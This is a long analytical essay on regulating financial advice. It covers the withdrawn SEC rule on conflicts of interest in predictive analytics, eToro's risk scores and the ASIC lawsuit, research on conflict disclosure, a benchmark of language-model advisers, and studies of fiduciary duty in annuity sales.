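In July 2023 the SEC, then led by Gary Gensler, proposed a federal rule that would have avoided the argument over what counts as advice. It would have applied whenever a broker or adviser used certain software in an "investor interaction", which the law firm Willkie describes as covering a broad range of communications and actions affecting investors' assets or interests. A notification would have qualified even if it recommended nothing.

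The proposed rule called this software "covered technology". According to Shustak Reynolds & Partners' *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, the term included any analytical, technological or computational function, algorithm, model or similar process intended to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct investment-related behaviors or outcomes", as quoted in Deloitte's *SEC Issues Proposed Rule Related to Conflicts of Interest* (2023).

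The withdrawn rule would have required a firm to identify conflicts of interest, which arose when the software took the firm's own interest into account, and then to determine whether any of them put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. The firm would have had to eliminate any conflict that did, or neutralise its effect, and to keep records of the whole process.

The provider in the earlier example counted its own revenue as part of the client's return, which raised her stock share from 49 to 54 percent. It would eliminate the conflict by taking its revenue out of the formula. It might instead neutralise the conflict by keeping the revenue in the software but using it only to choose between funds that were equally good for the client. She would get 49 percent in stocks either way.

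In Robinhood's case, retraining the software might not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose the software chose which notification to send each customer by predicting which one would lead to the most trades. The company could retrain it to predict something better for customers, such as whether they would still be satisfied with a purchase a year later. But the company could still favor its own interest when choosing which version to release, a gap that Feng and colleagues' ban on engagement metrics also leaves. The proposed rule would probably have covered that choice, since it applied to technology that "results in" putting the firm first.

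### Objections and replies

The definition was so broad that it covered even certain spreadsheets that firms used with investors, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *A "Super Intelligent" SEC Examination?* (2026). Covering spreadsheets made some sense. An adviser could use one to show Ruth, the 58-year-old with the workplace pension, what she'd gain by moving it. If the spreadsheet left out the early-withdrawal penalty, the mistake could cost her $2,000. But a small firm would have had to examine and document every such file, while the greatest danger came from apps that influence millions of people at once.

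A second complaint was the burden of checking every piece of software for conflicts. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Supporters could reply that the rule would have let firms use whatever tools they believed would deal with a conflict, as the ABA Banking Journal reported. That flexibility would have helped firms once they found a conflict, but it would not have reduced the work of looking for one.

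Ballard Spahr's *SEC Proposes Additional Conflict-of-Interest Rule* raised the possibility that the proposed rule was "a solution in search of a problem". I think that's largely right for investment advisers, because they already owe clients a duty of loyalty throughout the relationship, whatever software they use. Gensler presented the rule in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* as a way to make sure that firms met duties they already had. The objection is much weaker for brokers. Massachusetts spent three years in litigation without establishing that Robinhood's notifications triggered any duty of loyalty.

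The deepest disagreement was about disclosure. US securities law mostly makes firms disclose conflicts and lets investors decide whether to accept them. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the proposal, objected that it abandoned this approach. A client may reasonably accept a conflict to get a cheaper service. Schwab charges no fee for its robo-adviser because its bank earns money on clients' cash, and Robinhood charges no commission because trading firms pay it. A strict duty to eliminate conflicts could end both arrangements, even for clients who understand them and like the price.

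Neutralising a conflict would often have been enough, though. A broker could keep accepting payment for order flow but stop using its software to increase trading. Disclosure also works poorly for this kind of software. Customers look at a notification for a few seconds, and few would open a document about order routing before tapping it. If the software keeps learning, a description of what it optimises could be accurate in January and wrong by June.

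A narrower rule would have avoided most of these objections. It could have covered only retail customer software that a firm designs, trains or selects using its own revenue as a measure, or a proxy such as trades or time in the app. This would have excluded most spreadsheets but still covered Robinhood's notifications.

### From loyalty to care

The SEC never tried the narrower version. In June 2025, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. According to the withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC does not intend to issue a final rule, and any future attempt would require a new proposal. Nine days earlier, Atkins had told Congress that the agency would consider "how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build" (quoted by Seward & Kissel).

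Advisers' existing duties didn't change. Caiazza and Cao (2025), in *AI in Wealthtech*, remind advisers that they must still address their conflicts when they use AI, such as when a system routes clients into trades that may increase the adviser's fees. Atkins has since called the SEC's approach technology neutral. "Misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium," he said in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* that in October the head of the SEC division that oversees advisers told them not to wait for guidance on AI, which might come "too limited and too late".

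A law-firm article on Mondaq predicts that the SEC will now judge advisers' use of AI mainly under the duty of care. Examiners might ask whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised a tool, rather than search its inputs for the adviser's own interests.

The SEC's examination priorities for 2027, published in October 2026, partly support this. They refer to AI as "super intelligence", the federal government's current term. The National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* quotes three things examiners will check: whether firms' claims are fair and accurate, whether their operations match their disclosures, and whether their algorithms produce advice that fits investors' profiles or stated strategies.

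An adviser could give advice that fits the client's profile, make accurate claims about its business and operate as it claims, yet still be disloyal. For example, its software could always pick the more expensive of two equivalent index funds because that fund pays the provider more, while the brochure discloses the payment.

Examiners might still catch this adviser under other parts of the same priorities. They will consider whether advice takes account of costs, and whether advisers address conflicts that could affect its impartiality, including fee rebates and the management of clients' cash, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026). For brokers, they will look at how firms identify and reduce conflicts, as Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) explains. The SEC therefore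 still examines firms for loyalty, but it has withdrawn the one proposal that would have required them to check their software for conflicts of interest. An examiner who doesn't check the software may have to rely on what the firm discloses.

### Jars of coins

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure is an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars after a brief look from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could study the jars up close and each sent an estimator a suggested value.

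The researchers paid some advisers more when their estimator was accurate, and these advisers suggested about $16 on average. They paid other advisers more when the estimate was high, and those advisers suggested about $20. When the estimators were told about this second arrangement, the advisers' suggestions rose to about $24.

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted them by only $3 more. Estimates averaged about $17 without disclosure, or $3 below the suggestions, and about $18 with disclosure, or $6 below. Estimators who were warned about the conflict earned less money than those who were not.

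Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the lower weight they expect clients to give their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

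Later experiments make the case against disclosure look less general. Ismayilov and Potters put their result in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, and so gave better advice. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice. They also advised strangers they would never meet again, and had no reputation to protect or regulator to fear.

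It isn't clear how much of this applies to software. A program has no guilt for a disclosure to relieve, and a customer alone with her phone needn't worry about offending it, so the social pressure should be weaker. But the exaggeration could survive without anyone intending it. Suppose a broker adds a conflict warning to its language-model adviser, customers become more sceptical, and revenue falls. If the broker then keeps whichever new version restores revenue, that version may well be the pushiest, and its pushiness would offset the warning much as the human advisers' exaggeration did. Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot sold sponsored books to more than half of readers despite the labels, which suggests that a warning might then achieve little.

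*Nothing to Declare* suggests that disclosure may do more good by embarrassing a company into dropping a conflict of interest than by teaching clients to allow for one. This works only if the company can make money some other way and the disclosure is plain enough to make it lose customers. Showing "We earn more when you trade more" beside the buy button might be plain enough, but a paragraph about order routing in a brochure probably isn't.

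## eToro's risk score and what clients understand

A client who knows how her broker earns money still needs to know how much she could lose on an investment. The trading platform eToro, which Feng and colleagues criticise for miscommunicating risk, summarises this in a score from 0 to 10.

### Copying a stranger with a score of 3

eToro's customers can trade for themselves or copy somebody else. A customer who wants to copy looks through other users' profiles, picks one and commits some money, and the platform then repeats that person's trades in her account. eToro pays commission to investors who attract many copiers, as the UK consumer organisation Which? explains. The most popular one had 34,000 copiers with a combined $307 million, or about $9,000 each.

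In February 2026, Which? asked ten beginners to choose investors to copy. Most felt overwhelmed and chose popular names. Half picked the same top investor, whose profile showed a return of 155 percent over two years. His portfolio later showed a loss of 7 percent over six months. Ten people is a tiny sample, but their choices suggest that a high past return can sway beginners more than a risk score does.

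The score starts from how much each investment's price usually moves in a day. According to eToro's *Risk Score*, if a share typically moves 2 percent, eToro multiplies this by three and expects it to move no more than 6 percent on 99 days out of 100. The score also accounts for leverage (trading with more money than the customer has put up), how much of the account is invested, and whether the holdings tend to rise and fall together. Scores of 1 to 3 count as low risk, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as high. eToro lists these inputs but not the formula that combines them.

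Which? found an investor with a score of 3, shown in green, who had 14 percent of his portfolio in cryptocurrency. That score may be fair, because if all his cryptocurrency fell by 42 percent, as Ethereum did in late 2025, he would lose about 6 percent of his portfolio. The score on his profile is easier to criticize for covering only the last three months. eToro replied that users can also look up monthly averages and daily maximums for the past year.

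eToro gives its customers mixed messages about how far to rely on the score. In its tips for responsible trading, eToro recommended keeping it at 3 or lower. In its legal terms, eToro's *Risks Associated with Social Trading*, it warns that a copied investor's score may turn out higher and tells customers to treat scores as hypothetical results.

### Two portfolios with the same volatility

Even a perfectly measured volatility figure can describe two very different investments. Here are two invented ones. (eToro uses daily price movements, but yearly returns make the same point.)

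| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | +16%, half the time | +8%, 24 years in 25 |
| Bad year | −4%, half the time | −43%, 1 year in 25 |
| Average return | 6% | 6% |
| Standard deviation | 10% | 10% |

When there are only two possible results and the bad one has probability p,

standard deviation = gap between the two results × √(p × (1 − p))

The volatility is 20 × 0.5 for portfolio A and 51 × 0.196 for portfolio B. Both come to 10, so a score based on it would be the same for both portfolios. An investor could get returns like B's by selling insurance against a market crash, which brings in a steady income until a crash comes.

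The difference matters to Helen, who has $60,000 and needs $50,000 of it in two years for a deposit on a flat. With portfolio A, even two bad years in a row would leave her with about $55,300. With portfolio B, she has about an 8 percent chance of at least one bad year, and one bad year would leave her with about $36,900.

In practice B might get the better score, because B gains 8 percent every year until a crash and so has a measured volatility of zero. If a crash comes once in 25 years on average, a three-month record has a 1 percent chance of containing one. Which? reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority will make funds measure their risk over ten years, but two out of three ten-year records would not contain a crash either. Copy trading makes this worse, because customers choose investors with good recent records, and an investor like B has an excellent record until a crash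 causes a 43 percent loss.

It would help if an adviser also told Helen that B has a 1-in-25 chance each year of losing about $26,000 of her $60,000. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and B's own record probably isn't enough to do so.

### A test that was "very difficult to fail"

In August 2023 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued eToro's Australian subsidiary over contracts for difference (CFDs). A customer who buys a CFD bets on the price of something, such as a currency or a cryptocurrency, without owning it. If she uses 20 times leverage, $100 controls a $2,000 position, so a 5 percent fall in the price wipes out her $100.

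Since October 2021, Australian law has required a firm that issues such a product to publish a "target market determination", which describes the retail clients the product is likely to suit. eToro says that it does not provide investment advice, but this requirement applies whether or not a firm gives advice, so the question that the Robinhood case left open does not arise.

eToro's first determination listed five kinds of client, and a client had to fit only one of them. Someone with a medium tolerance for risk was therefore in the target market even if she had never traded, didn't understand CFDs and had failed eToro's own test, as ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2023) points out.

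New clients also had to take a screening test, which ASIC (2023) called "very difficult to fail". From January 2022, two parts of it could exclude a client. According to ASIC, a client failed the trading part only if she had never traded shares or cryptocurrency, had never used leverage, had no financial knowledge and failed a short knowledge check. She failed the risk part only if she was saving for a home or the future, chose the lowest of five risk levels, earned under A$200,000 and had less than A$200,000 in cash and similar assets. A person with A$5,000 who was saving for a home could pass this part by choosing the second-lowest risk level.

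Clients could retake the test as often as they liked, and ASIC says eToro prompted them when they chose an answer that might make them fail. The test excluded 8 percent of clients at first and 6 percent later.

A client could pass eToro's knowledge check without understanding CFDs. From about December 2022, the check presented five statements about CFDs, two of them correct, and asked the client to mark the correct ones. She failed only if she got at least four of the five wrong, according to ASIC's *Amended Statement of claim* (2024). A client who ticked every statement would get three wrong and pass. One who tossed a coin for each statement would have about an 81 percent chance of passing, or over 96 percent with a second attempt.

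ASIC initially counted almost 30,000 people who opened accounts and traded CFDs between October 2021 and June 2023. About a third of them had told eToro that they had no financial knowledge, and 3,179 had said their main purpose was to save for a home. eToro had therefore learned these clients' intentions and sold them CFDs anyway. ASIC argues that a weak test suited eToro because more clients meant more revenue from fees and other charges.

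ASIC later raised its count to at least 33,584 new accounts. About 22,125 of them lost money, for a total of US$24 million, or nearly US$1,100 each. The judge recorded in a procedural ruling that eToro's expert calculated a median loss of US$31.01 (Stellios (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v eToro Aus Capital Limited (No 2)*). The average and the median cover different groups of clients, and the expert left out the 4.3 percent with the largest deposits. A median, like a volatility score, also does not measure how bad the worst cases are. Both figures could therefore be right, since a typical client may lose very little while a few lose a lot.

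eToro argues that the court should judge the risk by what happened to real clients. ASIC replies that the law required eToro to judge it before selling the product, and that another of eToro's own experts agreed that its CFDs "are high risk". The judge admitted the new evidence and left its weight to the trial.

ASIC's claims were still allegations as of July 2026, because the court had not given judgment. Lawyerly reports that the trial began after a provisional settlement fell through. The last hearing dates ASIC has announced were 27 and 28 April 2026.

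Australian courts have already penalised firms for simpler failures under the same law. According to Mondaq's *Funds Update* (2026), one fund manager agreed to a A$7.125 million penalty for selling to 89 clients without requiring them to complete its questionnaire and to 239 without reading their answers. The eToro case is harder because eToro asked the questions and marked the answers. A ruling against it would mean that firms must also be able to justify the pass mark.

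### What the client heard, understood and did

An auditor could judge risk communication by what the adviser said, what the client understood, or what the client then did. A provider can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Feng and colleagues' levels cover the first two.

eToro did well on what it said about CFDs. In 2023 its website stated that 77 percent of retail accounts lost money trading them. About 66 percent of the new accounts in ASIC's revised count did so, which suggests that eToro wasn't playing down the risk. People opened the accounts anyway. Some may not have read the warning, and others may have expected to be in the lucky 23 percent.

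Letting people experience an investment's risk may help them understand it. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (2013), Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley had people divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read a numerical description of the risky fund, some saw a graph of its possible returns, and some drew simulated returns one at a time. A fourth group used a tool that combined all three.

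People who used the combined tool answered questions about the risky fund's expected return and chance of loss more accurately, and were less likely to overestimate that chance. They also put more money into the fund, as did those who only drew simulated returns. They were no more dissatisfied with their results afterwards, which suggests that they hadn't been misled into taking the extra risk.

Simulation would work less well for portfolio B. If Helen drew 20 simulated years, she would have a 44 percent chance of never seeing the 43 percent loss. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people who learned about gambles by sampling them tended to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted. A simulator for clients should therefore always show them the worst outcomes as well as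 some typical ones.

Most of the evidence on teach-back comes from medicine, where a nurse might ask patients to explain how they will take a new drug. *Teach-back*, a 2020 review by Jason Talevski and colleagues, found benefits in nearly all of the 20 studies it covered. But people can learn to pass a comprehension check without understanding much. In a 2004 review of informed consent in medical research, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel found that quizzing volunteers and going over their mistakes raised their scores, but cautioned that some may have memorised the answers.

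An adviser can make it harder for clients to pass by memorising if it asks about a situation it hasn't yet described. After explaining portfolio B to Helen, it could ask what would happen to her flat if the bad year came just before she had to pay the deposit. If she can work that out, she has probably understood. As with eToro's test, though, a pass is weaker evidence of understanding if the provider marks the answers and gains when clients pass.

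The third test, what clients do, is the hardest to interpret. Which? cites a 2020 experiment in which people took significantly more risk when they could see how successful others had been, especially when they could copy them. Kaufmann and colleagues' participants also took more risk, but after an explanation that improved their understanding. So the amount of risk people take can't show by itself whether the communication was good. A provider that earns more from stock funds would benefit from a tool that leads clients to take more risk, whether or not it improved their understanding.

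A better sign would be that clients with different needs choose differently. Suppose 40 percent of clients choose portfolio B, both among those who need their money within two years and among those who can leave it for twenty. If a new explanation lowers the share to 10 percent in the first group and leaves it at 40 percent in the second, it has probably helped. If the share rises to 60 percent in both groups, the explanation has mainly persuaded people to choose B, whatever their needs.

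### Good answers and investor outcomes in ShiJianBench

*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both what language-model advisers said and what their clients then did. The clients were simulated investors in Chinese funds, who made decisions day by day as real market prices from 2021 to 2026 unfolded. The 27 types of investor differed in attitude to risk, financial literacy and wealth. The researchers adjusted the simulated investors' behaviour to resemble that of 7,199 real users.

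Each simulated investor had four parts. One worried about losses, one chased gains, one followed the crowd and one made the final decision. When these parts disagreed, the investor was more likely to consult the adviser. The researchers ran every investor through the same market with and without an adviser, so they could attribute the difference to the advice.

GPT-4o then graded the advisers' messages for compliance, accuracy and personalisation. Compliance was pass or fail, and an adviser failed if, for example, it promised guaranteed returns, understated risks or ignored the client's constraints. A fail reduced the total score to zero. Otherwise the total combined three scores:

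total = 0.7 × investor outcomes + 0.2 × business value + 0.1 × content

These weights are inferred from the published results and reproduce them. The content score combines accuracy and personalisation. The table leaves out two simpler sets of rules.

| Adviser | Content | Investor outcomes | Total | Business value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised rules | 56.28 | 64.85 | 61.09 | 50.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80.98 | 64.09 | 63.01 | 50.23 |
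| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.69 | 64.08 | 62.68 | 50.75 |
| GPT-5 | 68.17 | 64.10 | 61.77 | 50.43 |
| Fin-R1 | 51.04 | 58.66 | 56.39 | 51.13 |
| FinGPT-MT | 41.71 | 58.88 | 55.55 | 50.83 |

DeepSeek V4 scored almost 25 points higher on content than the personalised rules, which gave fixed guidance based on suitability and risk. But the investors it advised did no better, and the rules came out slightly ahead on outcomes, though the gap is too small to mean much. DeepSeek's higher total comes entirely from its content score. An auditor who read only the conversations would have greatly overestimated how much more it did for clients than the rules did.

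The two models built for finance, Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT, did worse for investors than an adviser that gave only neutral information, which scored 60.99. They also had the highest scores for business value. The differences in business value are small, but in a total score that includes business value, an adviser can make up for harming its clients by benefiting the platform.

All the advisers passed on compliance, so this part of the benchmark didn't distinguish between them. Another weakness is that the grader, GPT-4o, agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Its agreement with them was 0.75 to 0.80 on the three qualities, while theirs with one another was 0.93 or higher, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

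ShiJianBench doesn't measure what a person understood from the adviser's message. Its simulated investors update their beliefs by extracting information from the message. A real client might skim it, misread a percentage or be too embarrassed to ask what a word means.

### Good and bad advice in the same tone

A client who can't check financial advice may judge it by how confident it sounds. Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the study that tested which client details drive models' portfolios, worries that language models give good and bad financial advice with "the same pleasant and convincing affect" (Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*). Lo concedes that human advisers can also be confidently wrong.

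Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how people read this tone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) by showing them models' answers to factual questions and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old and the questions weren't about personal finance, but a long, fluent explanation of a pension rule could easily have the same effect.

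One cause may be the way developers grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model trained to score well on them should therefore always guess. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting points for errors:

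penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Suppose a model puts the probability at 70 percent that Ruth, the 58-year-old with the workplace pension, could still avoid the early-withdrawal penalty after moving her money. On average, answering would earn the model 0.7 points under ordinary grading but lose it 2 points under the new rule (0.7 − 0.3 × 9), so it should tell her that the answer is uncertain and that she should ask the plan's administrator.

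Adding a disclaimer to every reply wouldn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show clients which replies to check. Suppose a model answers 100 clients' tax questions and gets 20 wrong. If every answer sounds equally sure or equally cautious, the clients would have to check all 100 to find the errors. If the model expresses doubt about 30 answers, including 18 of the wrong ones, checking those 30 would catch most of the errors.

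A provider may be reluctant to make its adviser sound less sure. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to use the adviser that some of them described as assertive, although its advice was probably no better. An auditor should therefore test whether an adviser expresses more doubt when it is wrong, and repeat the test after each update.

### Well-explained bad advice

Suppose an adviser recommends portfolio B to Helen and explains it perfectly. It shows her the 1-in-25 chance of a 43 percent loss, converts the loss to dollars, and has her draw simulated returns until she has seen several crashes. It also tells her which of its estimates are uncertain. She then explains in her own words that a bad year could cost her the flat. The adviser would score very well on risk communication, but portfolio B would still be the wrong place for her deposit, because two-year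 government bonds would give her the $50,000 with almost no risk.

An honest explanation of the danger can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The adviser explained the danger frankly and still recommended the portfolio, so the client may assume it has good reason to think the danger acceptable in her case, and she might go ahead because she trusts it.

An adviser can also recommend a suitable plan but explain it badly. Helen's adviser might recommend bonds for her deposit and a stock fund for the rest, but leave her unable to say what a bond is. If the stock fund then fell by a third, she might panic and sell at the bottom because nobody had prepared her for the fall. Good risk communication helps a client stick to a suitable plan, so an adviser needs to get the plan right first.

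## What a legal fiduciary duty changed in annuity sales

A fiduciary duty is supposed to make advisers recommend better plans, but it could just add to their paperwork. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) measured its effect on US sales of deferred annuities. They found that it raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, and that 16 percent fewer of the affected firms entered the market. The study covered only human advisers, but it shows what the duty itself can do, which none of the three proposed measures shows.

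### Selling annuities on commission

A deferred annuity is a retirement contract with an insurance company. The client pays money in, leaves it to grow for years, then takes it out, often as income for life. In a variable annuity, the growth depends on funds she picks from a menu, so she can lose money. In a fixed indexed annuity, the growth depends on a stock index. She usually gets only part of the index's gains, but a market fall can't shrink her account.

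A client pays the annuity's own fees plus those of the funds she chooses within it. The SEC's *Variable Annuities* gives examples of a 1.25 percent base fee and a 0.15 percent administrative fee. At the company that supplied the study's data, the cheapest fund on a typical menu charged 0.50 percent and the average fund 1.26 percent. A client with $100,000 invested would therefore pay about $1,900 a year with the cheapest fund and $2,660 with an average one. She may also owe a surrender charge if she withdraws money in the first several years, which would be a problem for Ruth, who needs $20,000 within a year.

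Brokers typically earn a commission from the insurer and don't charge the client directly. Suppose one annuity pays the broker 6 percent and another pays 3 percent. On a $100,000 sale, he earns $3,000 more by recommending the first. If the second were better for the client, she would struggle to learn that from a technical prospectus. A broker could even sell Ruth a variable annuity inside her new retirement account, which already defers tax, so the annuity's tax deferral would add nothing.

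### Brokers on either side of a state border

A January 2020 draft of *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* uses 2013 to 2015 sales data from one of the five largest US annuity providers. At the time, investment advisers owed a federal fiduciary duty in every state, while federal rules held brokers only to a suitability standard. But courts in some states had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries too. In those states, a client could sue her broker for losses from bad advice even if the broker had told her the truth.

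States differ in many other ways, so the researchers compared only counties along borders between states with different duties for brokers. They excluded New York, where providers sell different annuities, leaving 22,472 sales. The contracts on offer were the same on both sides of each border, so any difference in quality had to come from which ones people bought.

Clients on one side of a border might still have been richer or better informed. The researchers used investment advisers to check for this, since they owed the duty on both sides. If the clients themselves explained the difference, it should have appeared in the advisers' sales as well. The estimate is therefore

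effect of the duty = difference for brokers − difference for investment advisers

or 0.20 − (−0.06), which comes to 0.25 percentage points before rounding. The border counties also had similar populations, and the duty made no detectable difference to clients' ages or the size of their contracts. Clients could in theory have sought out brokers who owed them the duty, but surveys suggest that few people know which kind of adviser they have.

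The researchers valued each contract from its terms, its fees and the funds it offered, rather than from what clients later earned. This avoids having to tell bad advice from bad luck in a client's returns, which could take centuries. However, the values depend on assumptions about how people use their annuities.

### What a quarter of a point is worth

The average risk-adjusted return was about 2.8 percent a year, at which $100,000 grows to about $151,300 in 15 years. At 3.05 percent, the estimated return with the duty, it grows to $156,900, so the duty is worth about $5,600. The standard error in the draft was 0.11 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.47 points, or about $800 to $10,600. In slides from July 2020, the researchers estimated the gain at about $10,000 for the average contract, which was worth $140,000.

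The median robo-adviser's yearly fee is also a quarter of a percentage point, so the duty was worth about as much to these clients as having that fee waived.

Much of the gain came from brokers selling different kinds of annuity. Variable annuities' share of sales, normally about 88 percent, fell by 11 percentage points in favor of fixed indexed annuities. The variable annuities that brokers still sold offered better funds, with higher returns after fund fees, even though the average fund charged about 0.05 percentage points more. An auditor who graded brokers on average fund fees would therefore have concluded that the duty made their advice worse.

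Brokers under the duty also sold variable annuities with about eight more funds to choose from. The typical menu already had 97, so the extra choice didn't obviously help clients. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that courts and arbitrators consider the number and quality of investment options, so some brokers may have been choosing contracts that were easy to defend. The data can't show whether a broker was trying to serve the client or avoid a lawsuit. In this market both motives seem to have led to much the same recommendations, but they might not for every product.

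The gain might be smaller today because brokers have had to meet the SEC's best-interest standard since 2020. But the researchers expected a federal fiduciary duty to have a larger effect than one created by state courts, because firms would be more aware of it.

### Higher costs or better advice

A fiduciary duty could raise the average quality of advice even if no adviser gave better advice. Firms would have to spend money on lawyers and record-keeping, and if those that gave the worst advice could least afford it, they would leave and the average would rise. The researchers call this the fixed cost channel. In the advice channel, the duty makes bad advice itself more expensive because clients can sue over it, so firms have to improve their recommendations or leave. In terms of the steering condition from the Schwab example, the adviser has more to lose from steering.

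The slides set this out in a model, which in simplified notation is

profit = market factor × [g − λ(θ − a)² − ca²] − K

Here, a is how far the firm's advice falls short of what would be best for the client, and θ is the shortfall the firm would choose if it owed no duty. The firm would then earn g before fixed costs. Moving away from θ costs it money at a rate set by λ. The duty adds a penalty for bad advice, c, and may also raise the fixed cost, K. The market factor shrinks as more competitors enter.

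The firm's most profitable choice is

a = θ × λ ÷ (λ + c)

The shortfall drops by a fifth if c is a quarter of λ, and by a third if c is half of λ. The fixed cost K isn't in this formula, so raising it affects whether a firm stays in the market but not what it recommends.

The best advice on the market was better where the duty applied, and individual firms sold different contracts on the two sides of a border. Higher fixed costs alone can't explain either result. If the duty only raised fixed costs, the firms that remained would be some of the original ones, giving the same advice as before. The best advice couldn't improve, and no firm would have a reason to change its contracts at the border. The published study concludes that both channels matter.

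It's fortunate that the duty did more than raise costs, because firms that gave worse advice tended to be more profitable in the 2020 estimates. Suppose one firm's advice costs clients 0.5 percent a year and earns the firm $100,000 before fixed costs, while another's costs clients 1.5 percent and earns $200,000. If fixed costs rise from $90,000 to $120,000, only the firm with better advice has to close. If fixed costs stay at $90,000 but advice as bad as the second firm's carries a $120,000 penalty, that firm has to improve its advice or leave the market.

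The researchers also simulated stricter duties than any in their data. Advice kept improving as the duty got stricter, even though more brokers left. The direction seems believable, but the size of the improvement depends on the form of penalty they assumed. The simulations measure only the quality of the advice people get, so they leave out anyone who no longer gets advice.

### Fewer firms and small accounts

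Opponents of fiduciary rules worry most about low- and middle-income clients. When Massachusetts proposed its fiduciary rule for brokers, the law firm Davis Harman LLP (2020) warned that it would cut off most low- and middle-income residents from "their only source of personalized investment assistance". The firm argued that almost any broker who kept in touch with clients would lead them to expect ongoing monitoring, and would then have to provide it.

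The annuity study is somewhat reassuring. A border county had about three broker firms on average, so a 16 percent drop is roughly half a firm. The number of investment-advisory firms didn't change detectably. In the 2020 draft, total sales of variable annuities were also about the same on both sides of the border, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 10 percent. The remaining firms probably made up the lost sales.

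But these clients were 64 years old on average and put about $140,000 into an annuity, so they weren't the people Davis Harman LLP had in mind. Total sales could also stay steady while some clients lost access. If 20 clients with $10,000 each lost their broker and one wealthier client invested an extra $200,000, total sales wouldn't change.

*Fiduciary Duty in the Municipal Bonds Market* (2024) reports that advisers to cities and other public borrowers didn't raise their fees after a federal rule made them fiduciaries. Those clients borrow large sums, so the finding is weak evidence about small savers.

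In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule against brokers' conflicts of interest in retirement accounts. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that quarterly sales of variable annuities fell by 19 percent between early 2015 and early 2016, and sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent. The rule had not yet taken effect, and a court struck it down in 2018. Comparing two dates can't separate the proposal's effect from other changes in the market, and some clients presumably bought something else. Still, it's encouraging that sales fell most for the high-expense annuities.

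### When the adviser is software

A fiduciary duty changes a program's advice only if the provider responds to the duty. The annuity study gives some reason to expect providers to respond, since the same firms sold different contracts where the duty applied. But a human broker can also decide on his own to stop selling a bad annuity.

A mistake in software can also affect every client at once. Suppose 1,000 human advisers have 100 clients each, and each adviser has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding the early-withdrawal penalty. On average, ten advisers get it wrong and give bad advice to 1,000 clients. If a single program with the same 1 percent chance of error serves all 100,000 clients, there is a 1 percent chance that it gives bad advice to everyone who asks about the penalty, and a 99 percent chance that nobody receives bad advice.

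This could make liability a stronger deterrent. A client who loses $250 a year is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but 100,000 such clients lose $25 million a year. Their case might suit a class action well, because the software made the same mistake with each of them. But if their contracts require each client to go to arbitration alone, few will bother. Liability deters a small company less, because a start-up with $5 million can't pay $25 million. In the model, c could be high for a large bank and low for a start-up running identical software.

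Compliance costs per client would depend more on a provider's size than they do among human brokers. If testing an adviser properly costs $2 million a year, a provider with 100,000 clients spends $20 per client and one with 1,000 spends $2,000. A client with $10,000 who pays a fee of 0.25 percent brings in $25, so the large provider could barely afford to keep her and the small one couldn't. A duty might therefore reduce access to advice less than it would among human brokers, if a few large companies serve most clients. It would also protect those companies from new competitors, including any that give better advice. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing test clients that every provider can use.

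### A border study for automated advice

Robo-advisers that are registered investment advisers already owe a fiduciary duty in every state, so researchers couldn't compare them across state borders in this way. Researchers could study brokers' software instead, since Massachusetts now holds brokers to a stricter rule than the federal one.

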